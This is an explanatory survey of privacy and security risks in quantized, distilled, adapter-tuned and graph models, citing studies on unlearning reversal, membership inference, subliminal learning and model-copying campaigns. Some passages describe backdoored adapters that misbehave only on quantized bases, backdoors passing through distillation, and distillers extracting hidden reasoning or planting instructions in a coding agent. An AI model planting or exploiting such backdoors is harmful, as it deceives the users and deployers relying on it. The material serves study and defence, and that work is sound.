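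This experiment is inconclusive because stochastic rounding and 32-bit storage also produced larger updates overall. Yuan and Yuan therefore stopped other runs early, when a membership test gave results close to those for a retrained model. In those runs, the 32-bit update was only 25% larger than the update with nearest-number storage. Quantizing to FP4 still raised the overlap by 24.9 points with nearest-number storage, compared with 2.1 points with either stochastic rounding or 32-bit storage.

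In another experiment, Yuan and Yuan replaced bfloat16 with 32-bit arithmetic during training. They used a one-billion-weight model and TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, and allowed only 9.3% of the weights to change. When those were the weights nearest zero, quantizing to FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers by 26.2 points. When they were the largest weights or were chosen at random, the probability fell slightly. The updates were nearly the same size in all three cases, so the choice of weights must have mattered.

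The size of the weight changes also matters. In another test on that benchmark, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.000014 cut the rebound from 26.3 points to 7.4, although nearly all the changes were still in weights close to zero. Restricting 32-bit training to small weights in the 7-billion-weight model reproduced only part of the FP4 effect, with an overlap of 8.0. Rounding does erase updates, but the original account therefore seems incomplete, because bfloat16 storage makes them much easier to erase.

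### Which formats undo unlearning

The formats most affected are those that round a wide range of small weights to the same value. FP4 has levels at zero and at about 0.5% of a group's largest weight, but the next level is at one sixth of that weight. Per-channel GPTQ uses one scale for a whole row of weights. A row is more likely than a short group to contain an outlier, which widens the interval around zero.

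Yuan and Yuan applied GPTQ to one early-stopped model whose overlap was 9.1 before compression. Overlap rose to 19.2 with one scale per row, but only to 11.2 with groups of 128 weights, and it fell to 7.8 with groups of 64. With groups of 256, overlap rose only to 11.0, but the membership score moved about halfway towards that of a model that had never unlearned anything, so overlap alone was not a sufficient check. These results come from a single training run.

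Zhang and colleagues had found strong recovery with both GPTQ and AWQ. Their group sizes, which they did not report, may explain the difference. NF4 restored little text in the fully trained models at the usual learning rate, but at half that rate the overlap reached 38.4 in the one run tested. Pruning the smallest weights can also delete an unlearning update concentrated in those weights. In Gemma-4-E4B, removing 20% of the weights raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 47.5% to 60.1%, close to the 62.1% measured in the pruned original model.

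### Remedies and their costs

Changing how the software stores weights increases memory use. For Llama-3.1-8B, peak use was 41.7 GiB with nearest-number storage, 48.1 GiB with stochastic rounding and 74.6 GiB with a 32-bit copy. The change also requires retuning the learning rate and stopping point, because weights that previously stayed fixed can now move. With unchanged settings, gradient ascent with a retain term made Qwen2.5-1.5B forget the deleted answers almost completely, but the FP4 copy gave the answers it should have kept a probability of only 6.2%, compared with 75.7% for the original model in FP4.

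Zhang and colleagues proposed taking larger training steps but confining them to the parts of the network most involved with the unwanted text. When combined with NPO and training on retained text, this method cut the 4-bit model's overlap with the Harry Potter novels from 66.0 to zero, but its score for retained knowledge fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the method reduced the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1% to 0.2%. Yuan and Yuan's tests suggest that most of the method's effect comes from the larger steps. In one NPO run, applying them to the whole network improved both forgetting and retention compared with confining them.

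MASC, the method that Di Gennaro and colleagues published in June 2026, works on one token at a time. For each token in the unwanted text, it compares the model's score for the real next token, $z_y$, with the scores $z_v$ of the $k$ strongest alternatives:

$$m = \beta z_y - \log \sum_{v=1}^{k} e^{\beta z_v}.$$

Here $\beta$ controls how much the strongest alternative dominates the comparison. Training lowers $m$ only at positions where the real token still stands out, and stops when few such positions remain. It updates only an adapter and leaves the base model frozen. The next table gives results for 4-bit copies, where "text" means overlap with the deleted text and "facts" means answers to questions about it.

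| 4-bit model | News, text | News, facts | Books, text | Books, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 54.3 | 94.0 | 38.1 |
| Retrained | 20.1 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO, plus a penalty for changed predictions | 39.4 | 52.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on retained text | 7.4 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| MASC | 5.8 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 25.5 |

MASC kept the forgotten material from returning, and took 139 seconds on the news articles, compared with 4,063 for NPO with the prediction penalty. But the full-precision model's score on news knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 54.9 to 23.1, while retraining gave 55.3. On the books, the score fell only from 69.1 to 65.3. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report retained knowledge for the 4-bit copies, so it's unknown how much is lost after compression. Membership tests could still distinguish MASC's models from retrained ones,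 and the researchers warn against treating current methods of this kind as privacy guarantees.

The adapter may contribute to MASC's resistance to rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) recommends adapters for this purpose because they concentrate the update in fewer trainable weights. However, Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with adapters and 4-bit rounding, and found none that combined strong forgetting, high usefulness and resistance to quantization. Their own method simulates the rounding during unlearning and met their forgetting limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits in all three runs.

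### Unlearn first, then test the compressed copy

The developer should choose the deployment format, including the bit width and group size, before unlearning, because both settings can determine whether quantization undoes the unlearning. An 8-bit format is safer if there is enough memory. Yuan and Yuan recommend logging, during unlearning, the share of trained weights that have changed. In their TOFU runs, a share of 40% or less was a useful warning of trouble in FP4, though they don't offer it as a general threshold.

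After compression, the developer should repeat the forgetting tests on the file that will run, and compare it with a retrained model in the same format. If $u$, $r$ and $o$ are the scores of the compressed unlearned, retrained and original models, then

$$\frac{u-r}{o-r}$$

gives the share of the removable knowledge that remains. For NPO on the news articles, it is $(39.4-20.1)/(46.4-20.1)$, or 73%. MASC's result is about −54%, which means its copy reproduces less of the text than a model that never saw it. That isn't a better result than zero, because an unusually low score can reveal which text someone removed. The same comparison should cover questions about the deleted text, membership inference and knowledge the model was meant to keep.

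A company that fine-tuned a model on its own records can usually repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted ones. For pretraining data, a retrained model will rarely be available for comparison. Developers can then use the compressed original model to measure how much knowledge has returned, but not to determine how much a model trained without the data would have known. A developer who publishes the full-precision weights also can't control which quantization format others choose, and should test several, including FP4 and per-channel GPTQ.

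## Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs

Quantization and pruning edit the weights of a trained model, so the compressed copy starts with whatever information the original stored about its training data. Distillation trains a different set of weights. Suppose a hospital trains a large teacher model on patient notes, then trains a small student model to imitate it using only public text. Some researchers have proposed distillation as a privacy defence because the student never processes the notes, but the teacher's outputs on public text may still depend on them.

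### Probabilities, written answers and the student's own text

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Developers can get these probabilities from their own models or from open ones, but commercial services often withhold them. Hard distillation needs only the teacher's text answers, which the student trains on as if a person had written them. This is the form available to someone who wants to copy a closed model.

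On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given. The student therefore gets corrections on mistakes it really makes. In some recent versions the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student doesn't. For a prompt $x$, a reference answer $r$ and the student's text so far, $\hat{y}_{<t}$, training can reduce

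$$L_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's set of probabilities, $p$ is the student's, and KL is the same gap that soft distillation reduces.

### Finding the teacher's records through the student

Like a compressed copy, a smaller model trained only on public text and the larger model's answers can't contain more information about the private records than the larger model does, but it could contain nearly as much.

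In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used LiRA, a membership inference attack, to test whether distillation protects the teacher's training data. They trained many teachers with and without each record, distilled a student from each teacher, and used the students as reference models. Distillation weakened the attack on average but gave some records almost no protection. For 5% of the teacher's CIFAR-10 training images, the attack's accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points.

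In one example, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data by looking only at predictions for ten other pictures. Only two of those showed birds. The others had similar red colouring, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. A student that learns to copy those predictions also picks up this evidence that the parrot was in the teacher's training data.

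In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on language models. They split 11,000 instructions and answers into two halves, checked that the halves had no duplicates, then fine-tuned the teacher on one half and distilled students on the other. They tried six distillation methods and seven attacks. The highest AUC on a student was 0.83, from an attack that compares the student with the teacher's original pretrained version. The same attack reached 0.98 on one of the teachers.

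The leak looks much smaller at low false-positive rates. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, attacks on students from the OPT family found about 1.8% of members on average. Among a million candidates with 1,000 members, such an attack would flag about 18 members and 9,990 non-members. The teachers had also overfitted badly, with several attacks on them scoring above 0.9, so students of a teacher that leaks less should leak less too.

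### Which memorized passages reach the student

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured exact reproduction and got a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned a teacher on a million web texts, distilled a student on the same texts, and fine-tuned another model of the student's size on them without distillation. They ran the standard 50-token extraction test on each model. The table gives the percentage of passages each model reproduced.

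| Model family | Distilled student (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning, student's size (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 8.90 |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 3.45 |

Borkar and colleagues attribute the drop to soft distillation letting the student stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher's confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning instead pushes a small model to give the exact next token a high probability, even in a passage it can't otherwise predict. The passages the student did memorize were mostly easy ones. Of the 706 it memorized across three Pythia runs, the teacher and the ordinarily fine-tuned model had both memorized 676.

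In the Pythia tests, the teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not. The soft-distilled student reproduced 18 of them and the hard-distilled student reproduced 50, although both had the same overall memorization rate of 0.07%. Hard distillation is riskier here because the teacher may reproduce a private passage in an answer, and the student then trains on that answer.

A developer can also remove risky passages before distillation. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the 706 memorized passages and distilled again, the new student memorized only four. They had to train a student to find those passages, but a simple classifier could identify them in advance from the teacher's perplexity and how well the text compresses. In a test with three ordinary passages for each memorized one, the classifier flagged every memorized passage, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged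 were memorized. If it wrongly flagged ordinary passages at the same rate across the full million, it would remove about 2,000 of them, a small loss of training data.

### Reference answers that only the teacher sees

In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a reference answer. A hospital might use this method to keep a doctor's confidential notes out of the student's input. An attacker who already has a case and its notes wants to know whether the hospital used them in training.

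The student never trains to reproduce the reference answer, so its loss on that answer reveals little. On one mathematics model, the plain loss test had an AUC of 0.516. Lu and colleagues instead have the student write new answers and compare each token's probability with the highest probability from eight reference models trained without the record:

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \max_k \log p_k(y_t).$$

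If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest probability from any reference model is 0.4, the gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The membership score averages these gaps but gives negative ones little weight. In the mathematics model, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so a plain average over all tokens obscured the signal.

Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, the attack had an average AUC of 0.875. The best existing attack on each student averaged 0.614 with its usual method and 0.826 when it used the student's newly written answers, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student writes. The main test favours the attacker, who can see token probabilities and knows the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings. Lu and colleagues still found some leakage when the attacker could see only text.

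### Why the results differ

The four studies test different promises. The table shows whose records were at risk and whether the student trained on them.

| Study | Records at risk | Student trained on them? | What the attacker seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Teacher's training data | No | Membership |
| Zhang and colleagues | Teacher's fine-tuning data | No | Membership, memorized text |
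| Borkar and colleagues | Data shared by both models | Yes, or on the teacher's continuations | Exact text |
| Lu and colleagues | Reference answers shown to the teacher | Only on the prompts | Membership |

Borkar and colleagues' result supports distillation as a replacement for fine-tuning a small model directly on private data, but they didn't test a student that never saw the data. Their result also provides little evidence about membership inference, because an attacker can sometimes tell that a model was trained on a record even when the model can't reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on creative writing and brainstorming, while memorization was highest for classification and for questions answered from a supplied text.

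Jagielski and colleagues found that a higher temperature made membership inference easier, but Borkar and colleagues found that it reduced exact reproduction of training data. A likely reason is that a higher temperature passes on more of the information in the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers, which can carry traces of its training data, while making the student less certain of any single continuation.

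Leakage increases when the teacher's and student's datasets are similar, so Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing duplicates between them. Smaller students leak less but are less useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks on the smallest OPT student had an AUC about 11% lower than attacks on the largest, but the smallest kept 83% of the teacher's usefulness, compared with 98% for the largest. Replacing public text with text the student generated during training raised the risk, increasing one attack's AUC from 0.76 to 0.83. Reverse KL, a training objective that penalises the student mainly for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher, lowered the risk.

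None of these choices gives a privacy guarantee. A developer who needs one can train the teacher with differential privacy, and the guarantee extends to any student that learns only from the teacher's outputs and public data. If the student also trains on private records, those records need their own protection.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A student can also pick up habits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

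Later work confirms subliminal learning but disagrees about how general it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that its strength varied with the trait, task and model. One model, Ministral, showed no effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from the way researchers usually train the student. It appeared when they trained LoRA adapters of certain sizes and disappeared when they retrained every weight. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

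The rank-32 student's answers also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Its training examples had all begun with Qwen's standard system prompt, and without it the student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. When Nief and colleagues switched off the adapter only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared. Anyone checking a student for inherited traits should therefore test it with both its training system prompt and the one planned for deployment.

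The original experiments suggested that subliminal learning required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a weak exception. It trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Nief and colleagues had found no subliminal learning in Llama, but they used 10,000 sequences per dataset, so the amount of data may matter. Ordinary text appears to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do.

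*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering, which can often give a model a trait by shifting its activations in one direction. Traits that were hard to induce this way, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, also failed to pass to a student model. Part of each direction is specific to one model, which would explain why transfer to another model family is weaker.

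### Abilities, backdoors and refusals

*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that abilities can pass between models in the same way as a harmless liking for cats. It trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in words, then fine-tuned the original model on the trained model's answers to general instructions. In the strongest setup, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's own answers stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron student gained nothing from the Qwen answers, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, although direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. The Qwen experiment used adapters, so it doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues' finding about retraining every weight.

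*Beyond Owls* also concludes that backdoors can transfer between models with the same base. A hidden trait can pass through text that doesn't mention it, so distilling a suspect teacher isn't a reliable way to get a clean model. Many ordinary backdoors should still disappear during distillation, because a student that never sees the trigger gets no direct example of how to respond to it. Starting the student from a different base model should help, at least against traits that depend on a shared base.

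Refusals present the opposite problem, because the developer wants the student to keep them. A student trained only on answers to harmless questions gets few examples of refusals, and Just Security warns that a copied model may lack the original's safety training. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, the distilled Minitron-Depth model kept less of Llama-3.1-8B's safety score than of its knowledge score. But distillation can also discard unwanted behaviour and keep the rest, as it did in a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that Borkar and colleagues cite. The student needs its own refusal tests because the teacher's results don't predict which of these will happen.

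### Copying a closed model through its answers

Hard distillation lets a customer reproduce some of a closed model's skills without stealing its weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

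Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, so a provider first has to recognise who is doing it. A single request for help with code looks the same whether it comes from a programmer or a company collecting training data, so providers look for patterns across accounts. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* lists warning signs including new accounts running at maximum use and traffic on the scale of a large business.

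Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges that the company attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax. Anthropic based the attribution on request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is the provider's own account, but it suggests that a provider can detect a large campaign while it is still running. A project that needs only 5,000 answers would be much harder to detect.

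Blocking users suspected of distillation also affects people who aren't training models. Many Chinese users reach Claude through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. Lawfare reports that their customers include students, professors and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some of these resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers for distillation, so users may be supplying training data without knowing it.

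Another defence is to give suspected distillers slightly altered answers without telling them, but this can also harm honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers, and those customers would get worse answers with no way to find out why. CyberInsider reports that, according to US agencies, distillers run quality checks to spot degraded answers, so they may notice sooner than honest customers do.

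### The September 2026 advisory

The suggestion to alter answers comes from an advisory that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 8 September 2026. In it, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each company.

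| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Collection of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and attempts to plant instructions in Claude Code |
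| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning the provider keeps hidden. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained this way. They are more cautious about the state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

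None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the claims about particular companies. The commerce ministry responded in more detail, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

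The commerce ministry's comparison is only partly fair. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes American developers building products on Chinese open models, whose publishers released the weights for others to build on. The US complaint concerns closed models, whose terms restrict this use, and getting around the providers' access controls.

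### How much distillation explains

Chinese officials had already discussed the issue with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were willing to act against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

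The advisory describes distillation as the core of how these companies build their models. But when US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, several outside experts pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Counts of exchanges and tokens can't settle the argument, because they measure how much text a company collected, not how much that text improved its model. Measuring the improvement would mean training the same model with and without the American models' answers and comparing the results. Only the developers have the data to do this.

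## Adapting a model cheaply with adapters and graph prompts

Instead of distilling a new model, many developers freeze the weights of the one they have and train a small component to go with it. For a language model, this is usually a LoRA adapter. For a graph model, it can be a prompt, which here means a small set of trained numbers attached to the input. The component has less room to memorize private records than a whole model, but it adds a security risk because people also download these files from strangers.

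### How much an adapter memorizes

Where the original model multiplies an input $x$ by a frozen weight matrix $W$, the adapted one computes

$$Wx + BAx,$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$, the adapter's two thin matrices. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as the matrix itself.

An adapter may be able to remember a lot, because a model has many matrices to adapt. Adapting two in each of 32 layers takes about 4.2 million trained numbers. At 16 bits each, they fill about 8 MB, which is enough space for the plain text of several novels. We therefore can't tell how much an adapter leaks from its size alone.

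Direct comparisons do favour adapters. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA memorized significantly less than full fine-tuning in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models while still performing well on their tasks. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, made the same comparison with a stronger attack. It looks only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of the right token even there, though not by enough to make it the first guess. For each of these tokens the attack calculates

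$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

and divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. Changes of +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.2 would give a score of 1.2/0.2 = 6, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training data. The attacker runs each model once per text and trains nothing.

The table shows the percentage of training texts the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate, after fine-tuning on XSum, a collection of news articles.

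| Model | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 | 99.0 | 17.6 |

Guessing would find 1%, so the attack detected almost no leakage from the adapter on GPT-2. The benefit was smaller for larger models and also depended on the data. On AG News, another news collection, the attack found 46.7% of the texts used to train an adapter for Llama-2, more than the 39.4% it found after full fine-tuning of the much smaller GPT-2.

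Ran, He and colleagues (2025) also warn against treating adapters as safe in *LoRA-Leak*. They trained adapters for three language models, using settings chosen to prevent overfitting, and tried 15 attacks on them. Against Llama-2, the AUC reached 0.765 for news, 0.721 for assistant conversations and 0.775 for medical questions. Attacks that used the public base model for comparison did consistently better, because the comparison corrects for text that any model would predict well. An attacker can nearly always make this comparison, since an adapter works only with its base model and its description usually names that model. An earlier study that found adapters resistant to membership inference had used only the LiRA attack.

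Ran and colleagues tried four defences. Two reduced leakage while keeping the model useful: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers without an adapter. Neither weight decay, which keeps the trained weights small, nor differential privacy did both.

On this evidence, an adapter should leak less than full fine-tuning of the same model on the same records. The difference varies too widely to assume a value, so a developer with private records still needs to run a membership test, using the base model as the reference.

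### An adapter that misbehaves on a quantized base

In the quantization-conditioned backdoors described earlier, the attacker publishes the whole model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attacker needs to supply only an adapter. The user gets an untampered base model from its developer and quantizes it with untampered software. Rounding still shifts the base model's weights slightly, and the attacker's adapter responds to that shift.

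They built three such adapters. One screens requests for a moderation system, one labels the sentiment of financial news, and one chooses which software function to call. Each makes the attacker's chosen mistake on one kind of input, such as requests about a controlled substance, without needing a trigger phrase. The table shows how often each adapter made that mistake. The 4-bit columns give the range across five quantization methods.

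| Adapter and base model | Planted mistake | Full precision (%) | 4-bit base (%) | Honest adapter, 4-bit base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation, Llama-3.1-8B | Calls unsafe requests safe | 7.3 | 47.7–94.0 | 6.7–10.0 |
| Financial mood, Mistral-7B | Calls negative news neutral | 1.3 | 94.3–100 | 0–4.3 |
| Function choice, Qwen3-4B | Picks another function | 0 | 88.0–97.6 | 0 |

A full-precision test would have given little reason for suspicion. The honest moderation adapter also let through 7.3% of the targeted requests, and general measures of the weights were almost identical for the honest and attacker's adapters. Even on the quantized base, the attacker's adapters mostly behaved normally on other inputs. The main exception was the function adapter under one simple rounding method, where it picked the attacker's function for 14% of unrelated requests.

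The attacker doesn't need to know the user's exact settings. When Li, Zhu and colleagues used a group size or calibration data they had not prepared for, the attack succeeded between 24.7% and 99.7% of the time. In the GGUF format Q4_K_M, which they also had not prepared for, it worked on 44% of the targeted financial texts and 55% of the targeted function requests. An 8-bit base reduced success to 12–16%. Merging the adapter into the base before quantizing was an unreliable defence, because the attack still succeeded between 1.6% and 98.4% of the time, depending on the task and method.

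Their proposed check is to run the adapter on both bases, using inputs with known right answers. The tester sorts the inputs into groups, such as safe and unsafe requests, and calculates for each group

$$H = \frac{\text{answers right at full precision but wrong after quantization}}{\text{inputs in the group}}.$$

If $H$ exceeds a chosen limit in any group, the tester rejects the adapter. Suppose an adapter handles 56 of 60 unsafe requests correctly at full precision, and 20 of those 56 become wrong on the quantized base. $H$ is then 20/60, or 33%, which is above the 12.5% limit in the moderation test. Wrong answers that quantization corrects don't lower $H$.

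The check caught the attacker's adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected honest ones in at most 4%. However, the limit for the other two tasks was a generous 50%. In one GPTQ setting outside the main tests, the function attack succeeded 32.8% of the time and could well have passed. The check also can't find mistakes on kinds of input the tester left out. It still takes little effort, and anyone using a downloaded adapter should repeat it whenever the quantization settings change.

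A user who wants to keep a rejected adapter can retrain it on the quantized base. Retraining with at most 256 trusted examples cut the attack's average success rate to 5.9% for moderation, 0.5% for financial sentiment and zero for function selection. Halving the adapter's effect required no training, but it left the attack's success rate for financial sentiment at 29.7% and badly damaged the adapter's ordinary accuracy. Removing the adapter's smallest entries barely helped.

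### What a payment network can reveal

Graph models have privacy problems that text models don't, because their data includes relationships. For example, a bank might pretrain a graph model on its payment network, where each account is a node and each payment is a link, then reuse the model to detect fraud and estimate credit risk. An account's attributes, such as its owner's age or income, are private. Its membership in the training data is also private if the data covers only customers under investigation. The links are private too, since they show who paid whom.

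A graph neural network builds up its description of each account in rounds. In round $l$ it computes

$$h_v^{(l)} = \text{Update}\big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \text{Aggregate}\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big),$$

where $h_v$ is the list of numbers describing account $v$, called its embedding, and $N(v)$ is the set of accounts linked to it. The aggregation step might take an average. After two rounds, an account's embedding contains information from accounts two payments away.

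This mixing makes the model useful, and it also gives away links. Two linked accounts share information, so the model tends to make similar predictions for them. Suppose it sorts accounts into low, medium and high risk and gives these probabilities:

| Account | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. It is 0.997 for A and B and 0.24 for A and C, so an attacker who can only request predictions would guess that A and B are linked. The guess might be wrong, because two strangers with similar finances would look the same. Other attacks edit one account's details or add a new account, then check whether another account's prediction changes.

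Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *GRID*, measured the similarity attack and tested a defence. On Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, the simplest version of the attack had an AUC of 0.93. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, it found 95.7% of the links, and 76.8% of the pairs it flagged were linked, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of the unlinked pairs. Real graphs are much sparser than this test. Cora has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, so only about one pair in 675 is linked. At the same error rates, a search of the whole graph would flag about 5,200 real links and more than a million false ones. The attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already suspects a particular connection.

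GRID adds noise to the predictions after training. The noise makes the predictions for linked nodes about as similar as those for nodes three steps apart. It never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model's accuracy stays the same. GRID alters predictions only for a subset of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. On a network of 19,717 medical papers, this took under two hours of computation, compared with more than 12 hours when it altered every node.

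The next table gives the attack's AUC before and after the defence, at the noise level Lou and colleagues suggest. The stronger attacker already knows some of the graph's links and node attributes.

| Graph | Attacker sees only predictions | Attacker also knows part of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.930 → 0.685 | 0.964 → 0.704 |
| PubMed, medical papers | 0.869 → 0.675 | 0.970 → 0.708 |
| AIDS, molecules | 0.701 → 0.592 | 0.979 → 0.739 |
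| ENZYMES, proteins | 0.631 → 0.564 | 0.891 → 0.681 |

GRID makes the attacks less successful, but at the suggested noise level they still beat guessing. Reducing the share of links found to about half, the level expected from guessing, took roughly two and a half times as much noise. The noise can also make predictions less useful without changing accuracy. At the suggested level, a fraud probability of 75% can become 55%, which would matter to a bank that ranks accounts by risk. The experiments used graph models trained for a single task, so they don't show how well GRID protects a pretrained one.

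### What graph prompts leak

Graph prompt learning adapts a pretrained graph model without changing its weights. In one of the simplest methods, GPF, the developer trains one list of numbers $p$ and adds it to the features $x_i$ of every node:

$$x_i' = x_i + p.$$

If each account has 128 features, the prompt has 128 numbers. A variant called GPF-plus gives each node its own prompt. Another method, All-in-One, attaches a small trained graph to the input. The bank could train one prompt for fraud and another for credit risk, and use both with the same model.

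In *GraphTheft*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked five prompt methods on six public graphs, trying to infer a sensitive attribute of each node and the links between nodes. The attacker saw the predictions, the embeddings or the trained prompts. The table gives the range of AUCs for GPF-plus, the only method whose prompts they attacked directly.

| What the attacker sees | Attribute | Link |
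|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.78–0.99 | 0.77–0.94 |
| Embeddings | 0.75–0.97 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Prompts | 0.64–1.00 | 0.54–0.78 |

The prompts revealed much more about attributes than about links. This makes sense for GPF-plus, which fits each prompt to one node's features. A company that shares these prompts with an advertiser may therefore disclose personal data about every customer in the graph. A single prompt for all nodes could behave very differently.

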